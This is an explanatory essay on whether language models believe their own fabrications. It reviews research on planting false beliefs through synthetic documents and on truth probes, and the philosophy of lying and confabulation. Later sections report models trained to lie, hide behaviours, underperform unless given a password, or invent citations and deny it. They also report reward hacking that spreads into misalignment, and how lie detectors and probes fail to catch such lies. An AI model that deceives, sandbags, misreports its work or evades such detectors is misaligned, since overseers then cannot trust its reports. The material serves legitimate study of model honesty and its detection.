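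Documents were more persuasive. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, document-trained models kept the planted claim much less often. But for most kinds of claim, a search that returned the false account worked about as well on the model without this training, even though it had learned the truth. Giving way to a search result is therefore weak evidence of whether a model believed the planted claim.

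A model might pass all of these tests by playing along thoroughly. To check this, Slocum and colleagues told a model that had not been trained on the false documents to pretend that a false claim was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. Interpretationism calls for this kind of test. For subtle falsehoods and for events before the training cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the document-trained model did.

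A model can appear to believe a claim in one setting and not in another. The document-trained model used the false inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to critique a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. By Schwitzgebel's conditions, the model does not believe* the law, because a model should rarely deny what it believes*. But it also calculates with the law, so it does more than recite it. Perhaps the model has both the false law and the correct one available, and the request determines which it uses.

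Longer reasoning barely weakened the planted beliefs, and none of the four ways of lengthening it did so consistently. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, on six of the claims and told it to look critically for contradictions. To vary how much it wrote, they asked for up to 30 steps, asked for deeper analysis, told it to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day, or forced an exact number of tokens.

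In one published example, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. The models rarely changed position while reasoning, in at most about 10 percent of cases. However, the test stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that training for reasoning may not reward models for questioning what they already believe. If so, the model may fail to find the error more because it hasn't learned to question its beliefs than because it holds this one deeply.

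### A standard probe and an adversarial one

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on right and wrong answers to 200 multiple-choice items about what kind of thing a real-world entity is, such as a company or a plant. They then applied it to questions about the planted claims. For the cake, they would run the probe on the hidden state after the answer 450°F and again after 350°F. They counted the planting as successful if the probe classified 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

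By this measure, both prompting and document training succeeded for most claims that were not egregious. The probe classified the planted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. But models then abandoned the prompted falsehoods under pressure, so a probe classifying a claim as true is not enough to establish that a model believes it.

One explanation is that the probe had learned to detect the answer the conversation calls for, which is the true answer on ordinary questions but 450°F when the system prompt emphatically gives that figure. Consistent with this, telling the model to scrutinise what it had learned lowered the probe's readings more for prompted claims than for claims it had learned from training documents.

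*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used a different method and found a sign of doubt in prompted models. It translated the middle-layer hidden states of Qwen3-8B into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. They came up much more for the ordinary model with a false fact in the prompt than without one, but there was no such increase for a model trained on documents about the fact. The ordinary model was reading answers that another model had written, because it would not have gone along with the fact in the same way. When it did use a false fact from the prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. The result does not directly contradict the standard probe, because it comes from a smaller model and different false facts.

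Slocum and colleagues' stricter test, adversarial probing, checks whether any single direction in the hidden states separates planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had planted nothing about. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. They included planted truths so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting synthetic training.

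A toy case shows how the two probes can disagree. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for claims the model has learned to assert and −1 for claims it has learned to reject. The second is 1 for planted falsehoods and 0 for everything else.

| Claim | Hidden state | Standard probe, weights (1, 0) | Adversarial probe, weights (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known truth | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
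| Known falsehood | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Planted falsehood | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The adversarial probe learns to subtract the second number because its training data includes planted falsehoods. The standard probe's training data has none, so training doesn't push it to use that number.

In the experiment, adversarial probes exposed most of the planted falsehoods. They missed only document-trained claims: all of those about events after the training data ends, and three of the five about earlier events. Those three are the only falsehoods that replaced something the model had learned and that the probes still classified as true.

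The probe catching a planted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe could be detecting either the model's own doubt or some trace of the synthetic documents. When the researchers broke a similar probe down into separate signals, some were active on conspiracy theories or hypothetical scenarios, and others on what is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents use words for surprise unusually often, so the probe may have picked up on how they present the claim. If the probe misses a claim, that doesn't prove the model believes it either, since a nonlinear probe, or one trained on more examples, might have caught it.

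### Whether the claim guides later learning

A belief should also affect what a model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this with a claim about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to score well without doing it properly. Models that learn to reward hack in training can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, but a training prompt that describes the hacking as acceptable largely prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by first training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour.

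The model passed tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It spoke well of reward hacking, applied the idea in related contexts and defended it in debate. After the researchers trained it to reward hack, it behaved worse than models that had not seen the documents. Its misalignment score, an average of ten measures, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

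Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, a new association for the model, did steer later learning as intended. Jose and Stastny therefore suggest that document training can add associations but does not easily override existing ones. The planted idea was partly a value judgement, so the results might differ for a plain fact such as the cake temperature. Still, the experiment shows that a claim can pass the usual belief tests without affecting later training in the way its content would suggest.

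### Models that play a historical figure

Whether a model learns a claim or only learns to act it out seems to depend on how the training presents it. Slocum and colleagues put disclaimers at the top of the synthetic documents saying the content was false, and this weakened only the egregious claims. But when they trained a model on chats that instructed it to pretend the claim was true, it no longer asserted the claim once they removed the instructions. They suggest that this training changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers.

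In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Renaissance adviser. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that people in the character's era believed, and 120 false statements on similar topics that people in that era also considered false. For Darwin, the first group includes "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." Since all the statements are false, a difference between the groups should come from the character rather than from whether the statements are true.

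The researchers induced the characters with a system prompt, up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the conversation, or finetuning on 300 answers in character. They also used Open Character Training, a longer process that trains the model on a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then on its reflections about itself as that character. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, which behave badly in general after training on narrow harmful material, here mainly bad medical advice.

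To compare models, they put the probe scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

Here s is the probe's raw score for a statement, and F and T are its average scores for known false and known true statements. If F is −2 and T is 3, a raw score of −1 becomes a calibrated score of 0.20. If the raw score rises to −0.75 after training, the calibrated score becomes 0.25, a lift of 0.05 on a scale where 1 is the distance from F to T.

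In the behavioural tests, Sturgeon and colleagues put a false claim in the model's earlier turn. They then either replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" or asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Lift in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
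| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows cover claims that the character's era believed. In the last row, the lift covers denials and endorsements of historical atrocities, while the behavioural rates cover a wider range of false statements. (The 0.12 also appears in the paper as a difference between era-believed and era-false claims, so it may not be strictly comparable with the other two lifts.)

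The finetuned models gave answers that fitted the character's identity 98 percent of the time, but they gave up most of the character's false beliefs when first mildly challenged. This is a low rate of defence, given that models tend to stick to answers they see as their own. They often stayed in character while retracting, so they had not simply dropped the role. By contrast, they defended 64.9 percent of the claims that were both true and accepted in the character's era, which suggests that the model's own knowledge affected which claims the character would defend.

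The character did make some difference. Finetuned models defended 14.2 percent of the falsehoods that people of the era believed but only 0.5 percent of those they rejected. With Open Character Training, the rates were 62 and 13.5 percent. Probe scores also differed between the two groups under every method of inducing a character. But after finetuning, the era's false beliefs averaged a calibrated score of only 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths that people of the era accepted.

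Probe scores for individual statements also correlated weakly (0.21) with whether the finetuned models defended them. The models defended about 7 percent of statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and about 27 percent of those one standard deviation above.

These results suggest a way to test the role-play objection. If a chatbot invents a name only to stay in character, we would expect it to withdraw the name easily, seldom reason from it, and represent it as less true than its facts. If it instead defended the name, reasoned from it, and represented it as equally true, the fabrication would be hard to dismiss as shallow role-play. However, developers train the Assistant character on far more than 300 examples, so Open Character Training may be the closer comparison. There, the larger model began to deny things that the character's era did not accept, rejecting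 modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. After such deep training, it is harder to distinguish what the character believes from what the model believes.

### Fabrications that nobody planted

Training a model on documents that assert a false claim can lead it to treat the claim much as it treats the facts it knows. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models usually adopted a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and consistency between the documents mattered more than realism. Most stable fabrications lack this kind of support, and an invented package name may not appear in any document, so these results don't show that models treat stable fabrications the same way.

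Popular misconceptions are a better match because many independent pages may repeat and build on them. The experiment with disclaimers even raises the possibility that a model could learn a misconception from pages that warn against it. However, the documents in that experiment asserted the claim after the disclaimer, while a page debunking the seahorse emoji denies throughout that it exists.

For invented names and dates, weight editing may be the closer analogy. It strengthens one link without supporting text, and the edited models seldom used the claim elsewhere, which would favour the association account. But AlphaEdit was designed for simple substitutions, and the researchers had trouble fitting complicated claims into that form, so its failure may be partly technical. The edits also often had to override a fact the model knew, whereas a fabricated date of death for an obscure botanist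 may not conflict with anything the model knows.

A model's own fabrications are by definition answers to which it already gives a high probability, unlike many planted claims. The probability that a model gave to a false answer before document training predicted how well the training would work, explaining close to 60 percent of the variation between claims on most measures. Fabrications might therefore need much less support than the claim about gravity did.

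Planting a false fact can also change the model in ways that make it a poor stand-in for one that fabricates naturally. According to *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real entities from invented ones. If such a model then accepts an invented software package, the cause may be this general damage rather than anything it learned about packages. Similarly, an adversarial probe trained on planted claims might fail on natural fabrications because they lack the traces left by surprising synthetic documents.

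A more direct comparison would use claims that differ only in their support. Researchers could start with a group of obscure people for whom a model reliably invents a date of death. They would then plant false dates for two other groups of equally obscure people, using varied documents for one group and one sentence repeated many times for the other. They would adjust the training until the model gave all three kinds of date with about the same probability, then ask it what follows from each date, as in the Clara Venn example. If the model used its own inventions about as often as the dates from varied documents, that would support the belief account. If it used them only about as often as the dates from the repeated sentence, the association account would fit better.

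## Lying, honest error and confabulation

When a chatbot invents a source, users often say it lied. Whether they are right depends on what the model believed, so the noise, association and belief accounts lead to different verdicts on the same false sentence.

### What a lie requires

Under the traditional definition set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), you lie if you tell another person something you believe to be false and intend that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, but the comrade happens to be there. Under this definition, the prisoner has lied even though his statement is true.

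Several philosophers think that a person can lie without intending to deceive. Thomas Carson gives the example of a student who cheated but tells the dean that he didn't. The student doesn't expect the dean to believe him, but he knows that the dean punishes only students who confess. He seems to be lying even though he isn't trying to deceive the dean. Carson therefore requires instead that the speaker "warrants" the statement, or promises, at least implicitly, that it is true.

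With or without the intent, these definitions require a conflict between what the speaker says and what the speaker believes. A model that believes its stable fabrication is therefore making an honest error, however often it repeats the claim and however much harm the claim does. (The encyclopedia also lists a definition based on function, which counts any behaviour whose function is to give others false information. Even this would not cover most stable fabrications, since developers reward answers for looking right, not for being false.)

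It is less clear how strong the conflict has to be. Carson thinks it is enough that the speaker doesn't believe the statement, or thinks it is probably false. Seana Shiffrin similarly counts people as liars if they don't know whether something is true but assert it without qualification. On this weaker condition, an unhedged guess could be a lie. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.3 in one name and spreads the rest over many others. The first name is its best guess, but by its own estimate that name is probably false.

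Carson's other requirement, that the speaker promise the statement is true, excludes some of these guesses. Someone filling in a quiz sheet doesn't promise that each answer is true, and a model told to reply with only a name can't qualify its answer. The persistent errors that Kim and colleagues found under such instructions are therefore poor candidates for lies. A reference in a legal brief is a better candidate, because readers take it as an assurance that the case exists. The weaker condition also makes sense only for something that can have beliefs; otherwise a misprinted timetable would count as lying.

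### Patients who lie honestly

"Confabulation" has several technical uses in research on language models, but it began as a medical term. In the early 1900s, German neurologists applied it to the false memories of patients with what became known as Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder often linked to alcohol abuse. In *Introduction*, Hirstein gives the example of a man who says he spent yesterday at the office doing the year-end inventory, although he retired 20 years ago. The psychologist Morris Moscovitch called confabulation "honest lying".

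*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes a patient, Henry, who correctly says that he is married and has four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though the answer is 30 years. When asked how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. The second false claim serves only to support the first. A model can likewise invent details to support a made-up source when a user questions it, so consistent answers within one conversation are weak evidence that the model believed its original claim.

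Clinicians often distinguish provoked confabulations from spontaneous ones. Michael Kopelman's version of this distinction is probably the most widely accepted, according to Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues (2011) in *Confabulations (I)*. Provoked confabulations are common when clinicians test the memory of patients with amnesia, and they resemble the mistakes healthy people make when a memory has faded. Spontaneous confabulations are rarer and occur in patients with both amnesia and a frontal lobe disorder. It is unclear whether the two types are separate conditions or differ only in severity.

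Most chatbot fabrications look more like the provoked kind, because they answer a question. Berríos notes that the way someone asks may make confabulation more likely. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' experiment, persistent, unhedged errors became much rarer once the instructions allowed "I don't know".

Researchers disagree about what confabulating patients believe. One old hypothesis is that they are covering up a gap in their memory. Berríos points out a dilemma for this view. If patients are fully aware of what they are doing, confabulation is hard to distinguish from lying. If they are completely unaware of it, it is odd to say they have a purpose, and confabulation is hard to distinguish from delusion.

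The hypothesis also fits the clinical evidence poorly. According to Psychiatric Times, some patients with memory loss never confabulate, and in Korsakoff's syndrome the confabulation usually fades while the memory loss remains. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* accepts that a desire to fill gaps may explain some brief, plausible confabulations, but not those that patients act on.

By Hirstein's definition, a person confabulates if she believes what she confidently claims, her thought is ill-grounded, and she doesn't know that it is but should. The claim need not be false. A patient who has named the wrong day four times may still be confabulating when she happens to say "Tuesday" on a Tuesday.

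The best evidence of belief is what patients do. *Confabulation*, Fotopoulou's doctoral thesis (2005), describes a man who had not heard from his mother for a while and went to her house to check on her. The people living there told him she had died 15 years earlier, and he did not believe them. Another patient said his girlfriend would visit that evening. The woman had never been his girlfriend, and when the time came he was not disappointed and seemed to have forgotten. By the dispositional standard, the first man believed his mother was alive, while the second man's claim had little connection with what he felt or did afterwards.

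*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* reports that Armin Schnider distinguishes four kinds of confabulation, and that patients characteristically act on their claims in only one of them. So even if a model's fabrications are confabulations in the clinical sense, we still don't know whether the model believes them.

Hirstein thinks confabulation requires two failures, one in memory or perception and another in the processes that should check the result. A patient with only the first would admit to not remembering. In a roughly similar way, Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to admit that it can't answer unless a familiar name suppresses this tendency. But if a model has learned a popular misconception from many pages, such as that a seahorse emoji exists, it has no gap to fill, and its grounds for the claim are much like its grounds for many true ones. That error would be better described as a mistaken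 belief than as confabulation.

### Healthy people who misreport their reasons

People without brain damage also confabulate. In a study that Bortolotti describes, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose one of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, and shoppers tended to choose the one furthest to the right. When the researchers asked why, shoppers cited features such as softness or colour, and nobody mentioned position.

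Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have no access to the process behind such a choice, so they offer a plausible reason instead. Bortolotti favours this reading but considers two others. The position of the stockings might have made them look brighter, in which case a person who cited their brightness gave her real reason, based on a false belief. Or she might have taken "why" as a request to justify her choice rather than explain it.

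For the same reasons, asking a model why it cited a nonexistent paper is a poor way to find out whether it lied. If it says it remembers the paper from a journal, it may be giving the kind of reason people usually give for a citation. An admission that it made the paper up is also weak evidence, since models often concede a point under mild pressure.

Models can also be wrong about why their actions work. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports experiments on compiler optimisation and on tuning the settings of machine-learning systems. When the model could observe little of what determined the result, its actions often succeeded even though its explanations were wrong. When it could observe more, it often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. The explanations were about computer systems, not the model's own reasons, but the results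 show that a fluent explanation can have little connection with successful action.

### Indifference to truth

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's false statements are "bullshit" rather than lies or hallucinations. They took the term from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as writing that a liar misrepresents the facts and his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter deceives us about "his enterprise". For example, a student who hasn't done the reading may try to sound knowledgeable without caring whether what he says is true.

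Hicks and colleagues call it "hard" bullshit when the speaker tries to mislead the audience about what he is doing, and "soft" bullshit when he is merely indifferent to truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. Either it has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to tell the truth, or its intentions reflect its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, humanlike text. On this view, the model's correct answers are bullshit too. It may be right more often than chance, because true sentences are often likely continuations of a text, but so is a good human bullshitter.

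Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't fit a system that isn't an agent. This objection is stronger against the claim about hard bullshit than the one about soft bullshit, which requires no intentions. But because soft bullshit requires less, the label also tells us less about a particular model. Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that even a rock is indifferent to truth, but reply that a model, unlike a rock, produces what look like statements.

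A stronger objection is that some models have internal states that respond to truth and affect what they say, as Marks and Tegmark's experiment with swapped hidden states suggests. Tran's abstention test provides some behavioural evidence, since the model declined to answer more often on questions it kept getting wrong than on those it kept getting right. We would not expect this difference if the model were wholly indifferent to truth.

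Defenders of the bullshit view have two good replies. First, registering the truth is different from caring about it. A politician may know the unemployment figure and still say whatever suits the audience. An internal state that a probe can read therefore counts against indifference only if it also influences what the model asserts. Second, people hedge more about obscure subjects, so a model could learn to hedge about them just by imitating people.

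The imitation reply is much weaker if the model imitates people by checking whether it has stored an answer. It would then be adjusting its assertions to what it knows, and an interpretationist would need little more to credit it with some concern for truth. The argument from design is also weaker for models whose developers reward correct answers, a point Hofweber and colleagues made about belief.

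A model may also be indifferent to the truth of some claims but not others. "Bullshit" is a fair description when Gemma 2B represents something like "unknown" and answers anyway, but a poor one when the model represents a false claim as true and would drop it if it learned otherwise.

### Sorting one false citation

Suppose that a model asked for a source on how field voles sleep always cites "Marsh and Oduya (2009)", a fictitious paper, even at temperature 1 and however the question is worded. Researchers could run four tests in new conversations to find out what kind of falsehood this is. For comparison, they would run the same tests on real papers that the model cites with equal confidence and on answers that are plainly guesses.

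An investigator would start by checking whether the model gives the right answer or admits doubt when asked in other ways. For example, they could say that a stranger supplied the fabricated reference and ask whether it is genuine, or ask for a source and say that "I don't know of one" is an acceptable answer. If the model says the paper doesn't exist, it can reach the right answer at least some of the time. If it hedges much more than it does about real papers, it was probably guessing.

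They would then check whether the model's other judgements rely on the paper, using questions that don't repeat the original cue. For example, they could ask it to suggest reviewers for a manuscript on sleep in small rodents and see whether it names Oduya, or ask it whether a library should buy a copy of the paper.

Incentives can provide further evidence, but a penalty for errors and a reward for misleading the user test different things. Suppose the model gains 1 point for a real source, loses L points for a fictitious one, and gets nothing for declining to answer. If its credence in the paper is c, it should give the citation only when

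c > L / (1 + L)

A model with a credence of 0.3 should decline to cite the paper once the penalty L exceeds about 0.43, while one with a credence of 0.95 should keep citing it until L reaches 19. A penalty therefore helps distinguish a guess from a belief, but not from a lie, because a liar who loses points for false sources would also stop.

Rewarding the model for misleading the user separates a lie from a belief more clearly. Researchers could set up a game in which the model wins if the user searches for a paper that doesn't exist. A model that believes the Marsh and Oduya paper exists should avoid citing it, as it avoids citing real papers, because it would expect the user to find it. A model that knows the paper is fictitious should cite it to win. The test works only if the model is willing to play and avoids citing real papers.

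| | Asked about the paper elsewhere | Other judgements | False sources cost points | Misleading the user wins points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Says it doesn't exist | Don't rely on it | Drops the citation | Uses the citation |
| Guess | Expresses doubt | Don't rely on it | Drops it at a small penalty | May use it or invent another |
| Mistaken belief | Affirms it as it affirms real papers | Rely on it | Keeps it unless the penalty is large | Avoids it |
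| Isolated association | Affirms it mainly when the cue is present | Rely on it only near the cue | Depends on whether the model checks the claim | May still use it, because the topic prompts it |

Under the traditional definition of lying, researchers would also have to show that the model cites the paper in order to be believed. They could test this by telling the model that a program will delete any nonexistent source before the user sees the reply. The model would then have no reason to lie, but it could still guess without penalty.

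Some outcomes would remain ambiguous. A model might say in one conversation that the paper doesn't exist and cite it in the next, without responding to any incentive. The model may be lying, or the right answer may not have influenced it when it wrote the citation. Simhi and colleagues found that extra text in a prompt can make a model miss an answer it otherwise knows. Someone who blurts out the wrong name isn't lying just because he would have remembered the right one later. To call the citation a lie, researchers would need evidence that the model represented the paper as fictitious when it cited it.

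A lying model could also be mistaken for a sincere believer. If it lied carefully, it would make its other answers fit the lie, so it would affirm the paper and recommend Oduya as a reviewer. It could also avoid the citation in the game if it recognised the test.

A response to incentives also does not prove that the model knows its claim is false. Fotopoulou studied 13 confabulating patients and found that their false memories had a self-serving bias, which memory loss and poor executive function did not explain. The patients were not deliberately deceiving anyone. Training that rewards pleasing answers could likewise make a model favour convenient falsehoods without representing them as false. An incentive effect is therefore evidence of lying only when the model also has the truth available.

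In other cases the facts are clear and the only dispute is whether to say the model is lying. If the model has a credence of 0.3 that the paper exists and cites it without qualification in a legal brief, Carson could call this a lie. On the traditional definition it is a reckless guess, unless thinking that a claim is probably false counts as believing it to be false.

The reasoning model o3's claim to have run code on a MacBook Pro could be hard to classify even with all four tests. If o3 answers in a new conversation that it has no laptop, it has the right answer available. But when it made the original claim, it may have reproduced a familiar kind of sentence without drawing on that answer.

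## What this means for lie detectors

A lie detector for a language model flags statements the model makes while believing them to be false. Some detectors use the model's hidden states, some use its answers to follow-up questions, and others use a second model to read its written reasoning. A perfect detector would not flag a fabrication the model believes, such as a citation of the made-up paper "Marsh and Oduya (2009)" if the model believes the paper is real.

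A lie detector therefore can't do the job of a fact checker.

| Statement | What the model believes | Perfect fact checker | Perfect lie detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | It is true | Passes it | Passes it |
| False | It is false | Flags it | Flags it |
| False | It is true | Flags it | Passes it |
| True | It is false | Passes it | Flags it |

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call the target of their detectors a "knowing falsehood", meaning a statement the model believes is false. Such a statement may happen to be true, like the prisoner's answer in Sartre's story, but the detector should still flag it.

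The table leaves out models that have no settled view. For these, the detector's designers have to decide whether a guess stated without hedging counts as a lie. Adding a hallucination detector that looks for varying answers would not catch the stable fabrications that a lie detector misses, because those answers don't vary.

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements labelled by what the model believed when it made them, not just by whether they are false.

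### Why belief is hard to prove

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Most of the difficulties they describe also apply to lying.

Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead without working out what the predator will conclude. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any belief about what its owner thinks. One test is whether the dog keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. A model that developers have finetuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum than like a poker player who bluffs. The association account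 likewise describes stable fabrications as learned responses to a cue.

Role-play is another difficulty. One prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents and has an incident to hide. When the President asked whether the documents were secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were and described its ramrod posture and unflinching gaze. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think Gemini was treating the prompt as a fiction exercise. When they asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher had.

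A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's beliefs about itself. If so, a test that labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie would penalise a detector for correctly classifying it as honest.

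When a chatbot contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement it believes. Asking the model doesn't settle this, because a model keeping up a lie would lie again. Researchers therefore ask in a different context and assume the model holds the same belief there.

Smith and colleagues also consider ways around these problems. If researchers look for knowing falsehoods, they don't have to prove that the model intends to deceive, but they still have to prove what it believes. Researchers could instead take their labels from the model's written reasoning, which is often clear when a model plans a deception. But they would then label any deception the model doesn't write down as honest, and they couldn't tell whether their detector works on such cases.

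### Models trained to lie

Many tests of lie detectors use model organisms that researchers have trained to say false things. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) argues that many of these models may not be lying. A model finetuned to say that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. It could instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce the sentence without any sense that it is false.

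A survey of seven families of model organisms with public weights found little evidence that the models hold the beliefs they are supposed to lie about. For three families, including one that underperforms unless the prompt contains a password, the builders had checked only the models' behaviour. For another three, the builders offered evidence of belief, but a learned link between inputs and outputs could also explain it. The strongest case was a family in which each model was trained to assume the user is a particular gender and to deny knowing it. Even there, one model that was supposed to assume a female user assumed a male one in 23 percent of new test cases.

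*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the doubtful families. These models answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the user's message contains an irrelevant cue, such as a female name, and correctly otherwise. After each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be correct. Ordinary models that had been told to lie rated their lies 0.05 to 0.12 on average. Two of the models trained on the female-name cue rated their false answers 0.84 and 0.87 on average. For one of these two, none of the confidence measures distinguished its false answers from its right ones (AUROC 0.45 to 0.56).

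If these two models believe their false answers, a lie detector that doesn't flag those answers is working correctly. The ratings are weak evidence that they do, because each model gave its rating in the same response as its answer, and finetuning may have taught it to stand by whatever it had just said. Without the cue, the models were at least 90 percent accurate. Some earlier studies counted a belief that the model holds in any context, so by their standard the false answers would be lies. Cooney and colleagues count an answer as a lie only if the model knows it is lying in the context where it gives that answer.

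To get better evidence, Cooney and colleagues built 13 new model organisms from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They instructed the base model to show a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked, then collected its responses and kept only those in which the written reasoning clearly showed the belief. They then trained the model on these responses with the instructions removed. In one example, the model reasons that it knows the user is female, then tells the user that it has no information about their gender.

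Training can also teach a model to write such reasoning by rote, so they tested whether some of the beliefs affected other tasks. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model that believed the user was female chose the feminine "allée". The models trained on a gender used that gender in 60 percent (Qwen 3.5) and 78 percent (Qwen 3.6) of such cases. Even a perfectly consistent model might not reach 100 percent, because many of the questions have good answers that don't depend on gender.

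Another of the new models invents academic citations on AI safety, reasons openly about doing so, and denies it when asked. Its citations could look exactly like stable fabrications. The model counts as lying in this test because its denial contradicts its reasoning.

The table shows the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest statements it passes, so guessing gives 0.5.

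| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Hidden states during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | The hidden state as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a separate model that judged the written reasoning as well as the answer, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That score overstates how well it works, because Cooney and colleagues had selected training responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. The same judge scored only 0.53 on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers.

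Part of the drop comes from the threshold for a flag, which the researchers set so that each of the three detectors in the table would flag 1 percent of a set of ordinary answers. If the Apollo probe also flagged 1 percent of the honest statements from the model organisms, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only about 5 percent of their lies, since (0.05 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.52. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75.

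The detectors also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues instructed a base model to hide the user's gender, without finetuning it, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector already performed close to chance. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85, so finetuning probably caused its later failure.

A deeper problem is that testing lie detectors is circular. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have detected the lie by some other means. Their tests therefore exclude lies that no method reveals, which may be the ones that matter most.

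Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker is that detectors will be useful alongside other ways of auditing a model, which requires only a moderate signal. The stronger is that they will support confident claims about beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95 percent probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues consider this far out of reach with the methods they tested. Settling whether a model believes its own fabrication would require nearly that much confidence.

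Newer probes are much better at detecting lies about hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on a large, varied collection of knowing falsehoods. These probes distinguished transcripts containing a model's true hidden goal from transcripts with other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. They also worked well in the setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective, and they detected sabotage by coding agents with an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark.

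Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a claim:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the claim, such as the output of a tool.
- The model denies the claim under some pressure or incentive, but states it once they remove the pressure.
- The model does well on training text that it could predict well only by treating the claim as true.

The first two work poorly for detecting whether a stable fabrication is a lie. A question about a botanist's date of death usually comes with no evidence about the date, and there is no pressure on the model that could be removed. The third could mislabel an honest mistake as a lie. For well-known facts, Hollinsworth and colleagues assume that any competent model believes the truth, so a model that had sincerely absorbed a popular misconception would count as lying.

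### Probes that track something other than belief

Even with good labels, a detector may respond to something that merely accompanies lying in its training data. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by having three models play 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Of the 8,916 responses they collected, half came from the characters and contradicted established facts, and half were the ordinary assistant's correct answers to the same questions.

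Whether a model believes what it says in character is a separate dispute. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid it by defining lying relative to a "default belief", a stance the ordinary assistant states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They checked for a default belief by sampling five answers at temperature 1. If a character contradicts that belief, they count the statement as a lie even if it fits the character, because the user reads the same falsehood either way.

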